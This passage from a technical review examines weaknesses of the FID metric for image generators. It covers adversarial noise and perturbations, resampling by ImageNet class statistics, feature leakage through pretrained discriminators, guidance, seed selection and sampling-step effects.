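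Alfarra and colleagues used the same photographs as targets and as the reference set. This is clear because the unaltered photographs scored exactly 0.00, which happens only when a set is compared with itself. The noise therefore had the same kind of advantage as Chen's optimised images, and new photographs would not have scored 0.

The advantage is too small to explain the ImageNet result. The square root of FID is a true distance between pairs of means and covariances, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If the target photographs scored 2 against a separate reference set, the noise could score at most (√1.05 + √2)², or about 5.9, against that set. That would be a respectable score for a generator, and noise should score much worse.

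The CIFAR-10 result is less striking because noise that scored 9.94 would score worse than real photographs in a comparison like Chen's with 25,000 images, where photographs scored 1.99. Alfarra and colleagues show that noise can score very well, but they do not report a score for held-out photographs, so the direct evidence that noise can beat photographs comes from Chen's small-sample experiment.

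### Photographs with a terrible FID

Alfarra and colleagues also ran the attack in reverse. They started from a real photograph and looked for a small change δ that moves its features as far as possible:

maximise ‖f(xᵣ) − f(xᵣ + δ)‖, with no pixel value changing by more than ε

As in their reverse attack on IS, the changes were too small to see, but the FIDs were enormous:

| Largest change per pixel value | FID to CIFAR-10 | FID to ImageNet |
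|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.005 | 142 | 3,013 |
| 0.01 | 473 | 7,929 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Reusing the originals as the reference makes no practical difference, because sampling error is tiny compared with the score of 7,929. By the inequality above, the average squared shift in the features must have been at least 7,929.

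The large shifts in each image's features did not cancel out in practice, although the images could in principle have exchanged places and left the overall statistics, and therefore FID, unchanged. Luzi and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they made small changes to images to shift the feature means. They altered 50,000 BigGAN images and the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and FID changed drastically although they could see no difference in the images.

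### Altering a generator's inputs

An attacker who can change every pixel has more freedom than a generator. Alfarra and colleagues therefore also attacked StyleGAN2 through its inputs, so that every image still came from the generator. They used a version trained on FFHQ, a dataset of portraits, and computed each FID from 70,000 samples.

StyleGAN2 first converts a random vector z into a second vector w and then turns w into an image. Users can apply truncation, which replaces w with αw + (1 − α)w̄, where w̄ is the average w. An α below 1 pulls every portrait towards the average, which gives cleaner but less varied faces.

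The attack added a small vector to each z, chosen to push the features of the generated portrait away from those of a real one. Its aim was to raise FID. In a second version, the team altered w instead, using only 20 gradient steps. The descriptions of the images below are their own judgments, without human raters:

| Portraits | α | FID | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.0 | 2.65 | Some artifacts |
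| Attacked through w | 1.0 | 6.42 | More artifacts |
| Unaltered | 1.3 | 9.31 | Many artifacts |
| Unaltered | 0.7 | 21.81 | Clean |
| Attacked through z | 1.0 | 31.68 | Conspicuous artifacts |
| Attacked through z | 0.7 | 34.10 | Clean |

The attacked portraits with conspicuous artifacts had a better FID (31.68) than the clean attacked portraits (34.10), but the difference is about 7%, and Alfarra and colleagues call the two values comparable. The gap is wider for the attack through w. Portraits with visible damage scored 6.42, while the clean, unaltered ones at α = 0.7 scored 21.81.

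This comparison mixes quality with variety, although Alfarra and colleagues take it as evidence that FID is unreliable. Truncation reduces variety, and FID is meant to penalise that loss. Chen measured the loss on the same kind of portraits with a later version, StyleGAN2-ADA. Recall, an estimate of how much of the reference set's variety the samples cover, fell from 0.75 without truncation to 0.51 at α = 0.7 and 0.22 at α = 0.5. FID rose from 6.0 to 22.1 and 57.9 at the same settings. FID may therefore be working as intended when it is high for clean but repetitive portraits.

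The comparisons at a fixed α avoid this problem. At α = 1.0, the attack through z damaged the portraits, and FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68, reflecting the damage. At α = 0.7, FID rose from 21.33 to 34.10 although the portraits stayed clean, which suggests that the features changed more than the visible content did. (The paper gives the unaltered score at this setting as both 21.33 and 21.81.) Neither case is gaming, since both attacks made the score worse. Alfarra and colleagues suggest that a developer could use small changes to improve a score instead, and researchers have since trained a perturbation that lowers a generator's FID.

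### A better statistic or a better network

The network that extracts the features and the statistic that compares them need different fixes, and Alfarra and colleagues say that their work addresses only the network.

A statistic that is zero only when the two feature distributions are identical can fix moment blindness, because it would distinguish the ±1 feature from a normal one. Replacing Inception-v3 does not fix it, because Chen's proposition holds for the features of any network. When Chen used DINO, a network trained without class labels, draws from a Gaussian fitted to the reference again scored better than real features on CIFAR-10 (33.9 versus 76.5, where lower is better).

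A different statistic cannot fix the other weakness, because if a noise image and a photograph have identical features, every comparison of those features gives the same result for both. The noise from Alfarra and colleagues comes close to this, so KID or an exact Wasserstein distance in the same feature space would also move towards zero as the match improved. Fixing it requires a network that gives noise and photographs different features. When Alfarra and colleagues repeated the attack on a version of Inception-v3 trained to resist small pixel changes, the noise had an FID of 340 instead of 1.05.

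Chen's noise images depend on weaknesses in both the formula and the network. The formula uses only the mean and covariance of the features, and the network can produce features with the required statistics from noise. ZID detected these images because Chen had optimised only those two moments. An attacker who knew that the images would be tested with ZID on Inception features could instead match the features of photographs one by one, as Alfarra and colleagues did.

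## Lowering FID by matching ImageNet class statistics

Chen's noise images and those of Alfarra and colleagues got a low FID because an optimiser had adjusted their pixels. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered the FID of StyleGAN2's portraits from 5.30 to 1.78 just by choosing which of the generator's images to count, without changing the pixels or the generator. Most of that fall came from matching the statistics of ImageNet classes such as "seat belt" and "bow tie", which have little to do with whether a face looks real.

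### From features to class scores

The affine step from the features f to the class scores, or logits, is

logits = W f + b

Inception computes the logits for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from an image's 2,048 features x as Wx + b, where W is a 1,000 × 2,048 matrix of weights and b is a vector of 1,000 constants. If a set of images has features with mean μ and covariance Σ, its logits have mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. Two sets with an FID of 0 have the same μ and Σ, so they also have the same mean logit for every class and the same covariance between the logits of any two classes. For example, a portrait generator can reach an FID of 0 only if its images have the same average "seat belt" logit as the real portraits.

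Images can have the same logits but different features. W maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. In principle, FID could depend mainly on those directions. To check this, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saved StyleGAN2 at many points during training and computed the Fréchet distance once from the features and once from the logits. The two distances were almost perfectly correlated. The researchers treat this result only as a guide, because other architectures might behave differently.

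They also doubt that 2,048 numbers can capture what people notice in a picture. Feature spaces known to track human perception have about 6 million dimensions, partly because they record where in the image each feature occurs. FID averages each feature over the whole image, which discards its position. ImageNet classifiers also rely more on texture than on shape.

### Which parts of a portrait affect FID

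FID applies to a large set of images and has no value for a single picture. To see which parts of one picture matter, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and traced how the FID of all 50,000 depends on the added image. With N = 50,000 and f for the new image's features, the mean becomes

μ′ = ((N − 1)/N) μ + (1/N) f

and a similar formula updates the covariance. They then followed the gradient of FID back to the 2,048 maps, each 8 by 8, that Inception-v3 averages to get its features. The method adapts Grad-CAM, a common way of showing which parts of an image determine a classifier's decision.

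For each map Aᵏ, they averaged the squared gradient over the 64 positions to get an importance αₖ. The heatmap is the weighted sum

Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ

enlarged to the size of the picture. FID depends on each map only through its average, so the gradient is the same at all 64 positions. That means αₖ measures how much FID depends on feature k, and the map itself supplies the location. Squaring the gradient removes its sign, so the heatmap does not separate areas that raise FID from areas that lower it.

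In the portraits StyleGAN2 generated to imitate FFHQ, the areas that most affected FID were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for a person or a face, so Inception-v3 responds to whatever else it recognises, and heatmaps of FID's sensitivity closely matched the area of the most probable class. In a picture classified as "seat belt", for example, the important area was where a seat belt would be. Averaged over 50,000 generated portraits, FID was also most sensitive to areas around the face.

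Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call these fringe features. They belong to ImageNet classes that have little to do with the subject of the pictures, but a generator must still reproduce their statistics to get a low FID. The problem is smaller for subjects that ImageNet covers. ImageNet has several cat classes, and on pictures of cats the heatmaps mostly highlighted the animal, although "washbasin" and other background objects also had some influence.

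To check the heatmaps, the team added random noise to either the more important or the less important half of each image's pixels. FID rose more when the noise was in the more important half. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) later applied the method to several other networks in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They confirmed the result for Inception-v3 on portraits and found similar behaviour in ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes.

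### Matching a class histogram by selection

If FID depends on how often seat belts appear, an experimenter can lower it by correcting their frequency. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues wanted to know how far FID would fall if the images did not otherwise improve. They use the term "perceptual null space" for changes that affect FID without visibly affecting image quality.

A made-up example shows how selection can do this. Suppose a network has one feature, which is 1 if a portrait shows a seat belt and 0 otherwise. Seat belts appear in 20% of the real portraits but only 10% of the generated ones. The means are 0.2 and 0.1, and the standard deviations are √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The Fréchet distance is (0.2 − 0.1)² + (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.02.

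Now take 1,000 generated portraits, 100 with a seat belt and 900 without, and suppose that 30% of each group have a distorted face. Keep all 100 portraits with a seat belt and a random 400 of the others:

| | All 1,000 portraits | The 500 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits with a seat belt | 10% | 20% |
| Fréchet distance to the real portraits | 0.02 | 0 |
| Distorted faces | 30% | about 30% |

The distance falls to zero, but the faces are no better. Weighting the images would have the same effect as discarding some of them, if each portrait with a seat belt had a weight of 2 and each of the others had a weight of 8/9.

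The first experiment with real images used this kind of selection. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recorded the most probable ImageNet class, or Top-1 class, of each of 50,000 real images and counted how often each class occurred. They then drew images from StyleGAN2 and discarded any image whose class already had its full count. They ran the test on five datasets: FFHQ portraits, three parts of the LSUN photo collection (cats, cars and places), and AFHQ-v2 dogs. FID fell by 8% to 11%, including a drop from 5.30 to 4.70 on FFHQ.

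### Optimised sampling weights

The team considered a fall of about 10% too small for people to confirm by looking at the images. In the next experiment they therefore minimised FID directly, still without changing any image. They generated 250,000 candidates and gave each one a weight wᵢ. The mean of the weighted set is

μ(w) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and its covariance uses the same weights. They started with equal weights and used gradient descent to reduce the FID between the weighted set and the real images. This took about 100,000 steps and 48 hours on one graphics processor. They then drew 50,000 images at random, with each image's chance of selection proportional to its weight. An image could be drawn more than once.

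| Dataset | Original FID | After Top-1 matching | After optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (portraits) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 |

The optimiser had only five candidates for each place in the final set, but its weights reduced FID by 63% to 72% on the four larger datasets. FID fell by 42% on the dogs, which had only 4,678 real images and 25,000 candidates. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe the method as a form of adversarial attack, though much weaker than one that changes the images or the generator, and they do not recommend it for improving a model.

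The team fitted the weights to one sample of 50,000 real images, which raises the same concern as Chen's noise images. On FFHQ, the choice of sample probably explains little of the 3.52 drop in FID, because using all the real portraits instead of 50,000 changed the original FID only from 5.30 to 5.14.

The selection also lowered KID, a different statistic computed on the same features, although the optimiser had not targeted it. On FFHQ, KID fell by 87.5%, from 0.00152 to 0.00019. A version of KID with a different kernel, which compares all moments of the features rather than only the first three, fell by 88.1%. The weakness is therefore in the features rather than the formula for FID.

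Matching class scores alone produced most of the effect. In a separate run, the team optimised the weights to match the mean and covariance of the logits, then computed FID from the features as usual. FID on FFHQ fell to 2.22, a drop about seven-eighths as large as the one from matching the features themselves.

### Matching the top few classes

The last resampling experiment measured how many of an image's classes matter to FID. Top-1 matching uses one class per image, so it ignores combinations such as sunglasses and a seat belt. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues extended it to N classes by setting each image's N highest class probabilities to 1 and the rest of the 1,000 to 0. They then optimised the sampling weights so that the mean and covariance of these values matched those of the real images.

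The mean for a class is the share of images that have it among their top N. The covariance of two classes is the share of images that have both, minus the product of their means. Suppose "seat belt" and "sunglasses" are each in the top N for 20% of both the real and the generated images, but are both there for 10% of the real images and only 4% of the generated ones. The means already match, but the covariance is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 for the real images and 0.04 − 0.04 = 0 for the generated ones, so the optimiser has to give more weight to images with both classes.

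With N = 1, the result was close to that of simple Top-1 matching. FID then dropped quickly as N increased and levelled off slightly above the 1.78 that the team had reached by optimising the features. This method uses only the names of the top N classes, not their probabilities or any other property of the image. Matching N classes from the middle of each image's ranking had a much weaker effect. The other four datasets showed the same pattern. FID therefore depends largely on which few ImageNet classes the network ranks highest in each image and on how often those classes occur together.

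### The fall in other feature spaces

If the selected images were a better imitation of the real ones, other networks should also measure a smaller distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance of the same selected images with three networks that had played no part in the selection. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier. SwAV learned its features without class labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions and was not trained on ImageNet. The table gives the fall in each distance after the team optimised the weights for FID:

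| Dataset | Inception-v3 (FID) | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 66.4% | 37.0% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| LSUN Cat | 63.0% | 41.8% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| LSUN Car | 62.7% | 33.1% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| LSUN Places | 72.3% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 42.2% | 17.1% | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The Fréchet distance fell sharply on every dataset when computed with features from the two ImageNet classifiers, but much less with features from the other two networks. Top-1 matching produced the same contrast on FFHQ, where FID fell by 11.3% and the distance in ResNet-50 features by 8.5%, but the distances in SwAV and CLIP features each fell by only 0.7%. If the images had generally improved, the size of the fall should not depend so heavily on whether a network had learned ImageNet's classes. The team concludes that most of the fall in FID occurred in the metric's perceptual null space.

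ResNet-50 is a weak check on FID because it was trained on the same classes and photographs as FID's Inception network. On LSUN Places, Top-1 matching lowered the ResNet-50 distance slightly more than it lowered FID (10.5% against 9.3%). A researcher who used ResNet-50 to check an improvement in FID would often have confirmed one that people could not see.

The order of SwAV and CLIP is less consistent. The fall was smaller with CLIP than with SwAV on four of the five datasets, but slightly larger on cats. Stein and colleagues found that, among the networks trained without labels, SwAV produced the heatmaps that overlapped most with those of the classifiers. This may explain why the fall was larger with SwAV on portraits, where CLIP's heatmaps centred on the eyes and lips.

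### Checking for a real improvement

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues accept that the selected sets may have improved "in some minor way". Selection did not change any image, so it could have improved the sets only if the weights favoured better images or corrected the mix of content.

To test whether the weights favoured better images, the team compared random portraits from the lowest-weighted and highest-weighted 10%. Both groups contained realistic faces and faces with obvious flaws, in roughly equal proportions. The team also compared full sets before and after selection and found no clear difference in quality. They argue that a real 60% improvement in FID would be a major breakthrough and should be obvious in the images. They did not use independent raters and could have missed a small improvement, but their comparisons make it unlikely that the weights worked mainly by removing bad images.

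An improvement in FID is harder to dismiss when it comes from correcting the mix of content. If a generator makes too few pictures of kitchens, a selection with the right number of kitchens matches the real data better, even though no kitchen looks more realistic. FID is meant to reward this. The CLIP distance fell most on LSUN Places and LSUN Cat, by about 11%, so part of the improvement there may have come from a better mix of content. For portraits, a more accurate number of seat belts is also a real correction, but few people would say it should account for two-thirds of the score.

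Another objection is that CLIP may be less sensitive than Inception-v3, in which case a fall of 4.3% could reflect a substantial improvement. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reply that the CLIP distance responds to changes in quality. It was about 40% lower for StyleGAN2 than for Projected FastGAN, a generator trained with the help of an ImageNet network, and StyleGAN2's faces were visibly better.

This shows that CLIP can detect a large difference in quality, but not how the distance would respond to a modest improvement on StyleGAN2. The team also used a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. Stein and colleagues collected 207,000 judgments from more than 1,000 paid participants and found that distances from both this version and SwAV agreed poorly with human ratings of realism. Distances from a larger CLIP model and from DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels, agreed much better.

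A later replication used DINOv2. Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues (2025), in *Fréchet Wavelet Distance*, optimised weights for 250,000 StyleGAN2 portraits in the same way. They also measured a distance of their own, which compares wavelet coefficients (numbers that describe detail at different scales and positions) and needs no trained network. Lower is better for all three distances:

| Distance to FFHQ | Random portraits | Selected portraits | Change |
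|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 4.28 | 2.03 | −52.5% |
| DINOv2 | 420.2 | 414.0 | −1.5% |
| Wavelet | 0.338 | 0.398 | +17.8% |

FID again fell by more than half, while the DINOv2 distance barely changed and the wavelet distance rose. Percentage changes in different feature spaces are not comparable, so the 1.5% does not measure how much the portraits improved. But the replication answers the objection to the small CLIP model, because the DINOv2 distance, which agrees better with human ratings, also showed almost no improvement.

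### Where FID remains useful

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID highly dependable for tracking a single training run, and they say that very high values are a fairly reliable sign that training has failed. In their view, reductions in FID from small changes, such as a search over training settings, also generally correspond to better-looking results. They cite personal communication with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, which is broad experience but not a controlled test.

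This view is compatible with the resampling results. Within one training run, the architecture and the data stay the same, so a large fall in FID is more likely to come from better images than from a closer match in fringe features such as seat belts. Comparisons between different architectures or training methods are less reliable, because one method may reproduce fringe features better for reasons unrelated to quality. The team advises researchers to confirm such improvements with a Fréchet distance computed from the features of a network not trained on ImageNet.

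### Class counts in ImageNet evaluations

Class statistics can also shift published scores when nobody selects images by their features. Generating exactly 50 images per ImageNet class gives a lower FID than drawing 50,000 labels at random, which lets the class counts vary with a standard deviation of about 7. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* gives the FID of four generators under both procedures:

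| Generator | Random labels | 50 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| SiT | 2.06 | 1.95 |
| REPA | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| REPA-E | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| DiTᴰᴴ-XL (the paper's own) | 1.28 | 1.13 |

REPA-E leads when class labels are drawn at random, but DiTᴰᴴ-XL leads when every class gets the same number of images. Both gaps are under 2%, only slightly above the 1.3% that Dufour and colleagues treat as inconclusive. The paper suggests that equal numbers give lower scores because they are closer to the class distribution of the training set, in which 895 of the 1,000 classes have exactly 1,300 images and the smallest has about 732.

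*AlphaFlow* found that the choice had almost no effect on the distances in DINOv2 and CLIP features, much as in the resampling experiments. It also argues that using equal numbers of images per class may be more sensible, because it removes random variation in the class counts.

### DDPM and StyleSwin on celebrity portraits

Class statistics may also explain a ranking of two very different generators. Veeramacheneni and colleagues compared DDPM, an early diffusion model, with StyleSwin, a GAN built from transformer layers. They used 30,000 images for CelebA-HQ, a high-quality set of celebrity portraits, and for LSUN Church:

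| Dataset | Distance | DDPM | StyleSwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | FID | 19.10 | 23.26 |
| CelebA-HQ | DINOv2 | 341.8 | 255.4 |
| CelebA-HQ | Wavelet | 4.70 | 1.53 |
| LSUN Church | FID | 9.48 | 3.19 |
| LSUN Church | DINOv2 | 454.4 | 436.0 |
| LSUN Church | Wavelet | 3.55 | 2.84 |

On churches, StyleSwin was better than DDPM by FID and by the DINOv2 and wavelet distances. On the CelebA-HQ portraits, it was still better by the DINOv2 and wavelet distances, but DDPM had the lower FID. Veeramacheneni and colleagues judged StyleSwin's portraits to be better, and they explain DDPM's lower FID with histograms of the Top-1 classes. DDPM's histogram was closer to that of the real portraits, while on churches the two generators had similar histograms.

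The explanation fits the resampling results, but the evidence for it is indirect. StyleSwin's FID on the portraits would have to fall by 18% to equal DDPM's, whereas Top-1 matching lowered StyleGAN2's scores by at most 11%. StyleSwin's class histogram may have been further from the real one than StyleGAN2's was, or combinations of classes may account for the rest of the difference. Selecting StyleSwin portraits that match the real class histogram would test directly whether its FID drops below DDPM's. The same paper's human study, which had 50 volunteers, did not include this pair of generators.

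Veeramacheneni and colleagues also measured a much higher FID for StyleSwin on CelebA-HQ than the paper that introduced the generator. They got 23.26, while *StyleSwin* (2021) reports 3.25 at the same resolution, using 30,000 generated images and the whole training set. The two papers nearly agree on churches, with 2.95 and 3.19, so the problem seems specific to the portraits. A different version of Inception-v3 is unlikely to explain the gap, since Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that switching versions changed StyleGAN2's FID on FFHQ only from 5.30 to 3.69. Some other difference in the evaluation, such as how the portraits were prepared, may have contributed to StyleSwin's poor score and therefore to the reversal.

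## FID gains without matching quality in ordinary research

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues set out to lower FID without improving the images. Researchers can do the same by accident when they choose how to train a generator, how to sample from it and which run to report. Barratt and Sharma predicted that selecting models by score over the long run would push them towards producing adversarial examples, but the cases documented so far are more ordinary.

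### ImageNet features in the training signal

A GAN's generator learns to reproduce whatever its discriminator can check. In Projected FastGAN, the discriminator checks features computed from the images by EfficientNet, a pretrained ImageNet classifier, instead of raw pixels. Axel Sauer and colleagues introduced this design in 2021, and it made GANs train much faster and reach a much lower FID. If EfficientNet's features register seat belts, the discriminator can detect that generated portraits have too few of them, and the generator will add more. FID then falls because it is computed from the features of Inception-v3, which learned the same ImageNet classes.

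Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained Projected FastGAN on the FFHQ portraits and compared it with StyleGAN2 at a point where the two had similar FIDs:

| Measure on FFHQ | Result |
|---|---|
| FID | Roughly equal |
| Recall (coverage of the real variety) | Similar |
| Fréchet distance in CLIP features | About 40% lower for StyleGAN2 |
| Distorted faces in random samples | Many more from Projected FastGAN |
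| Human study by Sauer and colleagues | StyleGAN2 better in quality and variety |

StyleGAN2 had a CLIP distance of 2.76 in the resampling experiments. If it was about the same here, Projected FastGAN's was around 4.6. For comparison, the resampling that cut StyleGAN2's FID by two-thirds changed its CLIP distance by only 4.3%.

The comparison shows that two generators with the same FID can differ in ways people easily see. It is weaker evidence that leaked ImageNet features were the cause, because the two GANs also differ in architecture. Training the same FastGAN with and without ImageNet features would be a more direct test. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues infer the leak from the discriminator's design and their resampling results. They object to trusting FID after pretraining, not to pretraining itself. They suspect similar interference when researchers use ImageNet classifiers to filter training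 data or tune a sampler.

A loss function could leak the same information. Song and Dhariwal (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, raised this concern about LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look that compares their features in an ImageNet-trained network. A consistency model turns noise into an image in a single step. During training, it has to give nearly the same output for two versions of a picture with slightly different amounts of noise, and earlier consistency models used LPIPS to measure the difference between the outputs. Song and Dhariwal warned that this could bias FID, because LPIPS and FID both rely on networks trained on ImageNet. They replaced LPIPS with a formula that uses only pixel values:

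d(x, y) = √(‖x − y‖² + c²) − c

This behaves like the squared distance between the images when the difference is small and like the plain distance when it is large, so outliers have less influence. The constant c sets where the change happens.

With one sampling step, the earlier models trained directly on data with LPIPS had an FID of 8.70 on CIFAR-10 and 13.0 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, while the new models had 2.51 and 3.25. But Song and Dhariwal also changed the noise schedule and several other parts of training, and their best models were twice as deep. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 that held the other improvements fixed, LPIPS clearly beat the squared pixel distance, and the new formula overtook LPIPS once training used many more noise levels.

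These results show that a consistency model does not need LPIPS. They do not show how much LPIPS had biased the earlier scores in the models' favor. Such a bias is plausible, but measuring it would require human ratings or a network not trained on ImageNet. Song and Dhariwal were concerned enough about it to leave generators based on FastGAN and StyleGAN-XL out of their comparisons, because both use ImageNet features in their discriminators.

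Many recent generators also learn from pretrained networks. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* lists six ImageNet generators trained with "semantic distillation", meaning they use the features of a pretrained vision network. REPA and RAE-XL use DINOv2, which was trained without class labels, so its overlap with Inception-v3 is less direct than EfficientNet's. However, the same kind of leak could improve any score that uses DINOv2.

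### Guidance and the fear of fooling the classifier

Guidance changes a generator's scores without retraining it. Ho and Salimans suspected that classifier guidance might improve IS and FID only by fooling classifiers, and they reached a high IS without using a classifier. They also suggested that classifier guidance might improve these scores because following a classifier's gradient resembles GAN training, and GANs were already known to score well.

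In symbols, their classifier-free method combines the noise estimates for the current image z with and without the class label c:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

This formula could still be said to contain a classifier. By Bayes' rule, p(c|z) is proportional to p(z|c)/p(z), so a model of images with and without labels is implicitly a classifier. If both noise estimates were exact, their difference would point along that classifier's gradient. Ho and Salimans argue that real estimates come from unconstrained neural networks, and that their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. The implicit classifier also comes from a model trained to remove noise, so there is little reason to expect it to share the particular weaknesses of Inception-v3.

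Guidance without a classifier improved FID as well as IS. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, its best FID was 2.43, better than the 2.97 of a leading diffusion model with classifier guidance. At 64 by 64 pixels, a guidance strength of w = 0.1 lowered FID from 1.80 to 1.55. The FID gains therefore do not depend on fooling a classifier either.

Tuning guidance for FID creates a different problem, because the best FID comes at much weaker guidance than people use in practice. Software for text-to-image models usually gives the strength as a scale equal to 1 + w. Ho and Salimans got their best FIDs at scales of 1.1 and 1.3. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, used a scale of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image model. The models and tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the same conflict appears within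 a single model. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, show that raising the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 1.5 steadily worsens its FID against COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, but improves its score from ImageReward, a network trained to predict which images people will prefer for a given prompt.

Guidance also has a large effect on reported FID. Dufour and colleagues measured an average FID of 34.7 for 25 copies of a small SiT model without guidance, and 7.4 for the same copies with tuned guidance. Much of this gain is probably visible in the images, because guidance makes each one a clearer example of its class. But a comparison of FID between two papers also depends on how carefully each team tuned the guidance.

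### Choosing the luckiest run

A team that trains the same model several times and reports the best FID gets a lower score without improving its method. To measure this variation, Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of a model, changing only the random seed, and scored each one on ten separate sets of samples. Without guidance, the 250 FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, a spread of about 6%.

The seed controls three things during training, and the team varied them one at a time. The table gives the standard deviation of FID between networks:

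| What varied | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Noise added to the training images | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Order of the training data | 0.221 |
| Nothing except rounding differences in the hardware | 0.047 |

Scoring new samples from a fixed network gave a standard deviation of 0.137. Most papers that report an error bar include only this smaller source of variation.

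The standard deviation between networks is about 1.3% of the average FID. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs will beat the average by about 1.2 standard deviations, or 1.5%. The best of 25 will beat it by about 2 standard deviations, or 2.6%. The actual best of the 25 networks was 2.8% better than the average. When two single runs are compared, both vary, so the difference has to reach about 3.6% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Dufour and colleagues advise against treating gains below 3 or 4% as real without further training runs. On their project page, they suggest 2% as a quick first check.

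FID still varied between runs when models were larger and trained for longer. Across four model sizes and up to 2 million training steps, the standard deviation stayed between 0.7% and 2.1% of the average FID. For the largest model, the luckiest run reached the same FID after 1 million steps as the unluckiest did after 2 million. A team that tested a new method and compared two such runs could have wrongly reported that the method halved training time.

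Tuned guidance reduced the variation to 0.67% of the average but changed which networks scored best. The rank correlation between unguided and guided scores was 0.73, and eight of the 25 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. A team can therefore choose between two reasonable protocols that favour different seeds, as well as among the seeds themselves.

All these measurements come from one family of generators on ImageNet, and the percentages may differ elsewhere. Luck alone cannot explain large improvements in FID. Dufour and colleagues compared images from versions of their largest model with FIDs from 43 down to 3.6, and the improvement was easy to see.

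### More sampling steps can worsen FID

Luck adds error in both directions. A more serious problem is a setting that consistently improves the images but worsens FID. One such setting is the number of denoising steps. More steps reduce the numerical error in each image, and Lee and Pak tested what this does to FID. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 steps, kept the starting noise the same for each prompt, and generated one image for every photograph in the reference set. ImageReward generally rose with the number of steps, but the effect on FID depended on the reference set:

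| Reference set | Content | FID as steps increase |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, CelebA-HQ | Portraits | Improves |
| MJHQ-30K | Varied images | In between |
| ImageNet, Flickr30K, COCO | Varied photographs | Worsens |

Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how tightly the features of each reference set cluster. They measured clustering by the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbour, and this distance accounted for 71% of the variation in how FID responded to extra steps. On portraits, FID mostly tracked precision, an estimate of how many generated images look like real ones. On the more varied sets, it tracked recall more closely, so a loss of variety could outweigh an improvement in individual images. The 71% is a rough figure because it comes from only six reference sets, and portraits differ from varied photographs in many ways besides clustering. The response to extra steps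 still depended on the reference set when Lee and Pak replaced the FID formula with KID or the Inception network with DINOv2.

Lee and Kim looked for the content behind the conflict on COCO. They split the movement that FID measures, from the reference Gaussian to the generated one, into separate directions in the feature space, each a weighted combination of the 2,048 features. For a direction w of length 1, the contribution is

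FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²]

where x is a point from the reference Gaussian and T(x) is the place it moves to. For any set of 2,048 perpendicular directions, the contributions add up to FID.

At 50 steps, FID was 14.6. A single direction contributed 24% of it, and the next largest contributed 3.8%. To find out what the main direction represented, Lee and Kim wrote a pair of opposing descriptions for each of 24 photographic concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to find the COCO photographs that best fitted each description and compared the average Inception features of the two groups. The main direction corresponded most closely to simplicity of composition. Stable Diffusion's images were simpler than the COCO photographs, with fewer objects.

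Extra steps widened this difference. Between 15 and 50 steps, the gap in average simplicity grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations, and this one direction accounted for 66% of the net rise in FID. The contribution from the 440 or so most important directions rose by 1.62 times the net amount. The contribution from the remaining directions fell by 0.62 times the net amount, because extra steps brought the amount of variation in them closer to that of the photographs. Simplicity therefore accounts for about 41% of the rise within the leading group, still far more than any other direction.

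FID is working as it should here. COCO photographs are cluttered and the generated images become less so, so their distance to COCO should increase. But that distance should not be read as a measure of image quality. A developer who chose the number of steps by FID would pick a low number and get worse individual images. Lee and Kim point out that researchers often accept a faster sampling method once it matches or lowers FID, and that a matching or lower FID does not prove the images are as good as before.

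Neither paper asked people to rate this series of images, so the evidence for better images also comes from a learned score, ImageReward. ImageReward might give higher scores to simple compositions, in which case part of its disagreement with FID would come from the different biases of the two networks. However, more steps also reduce numerical error, which is an independent reason to expect better images.

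### Human judgments of faces from one GAN

When people do judge the images, they agree with FID over a wide range. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) showed 20 participants 720 photographs of faces and 720 generated faces, each for 350 milliseconds, and asked whether each was real or fake. The generated faces came from 24 stages in the training of one GAN, 30 from each stage, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68.

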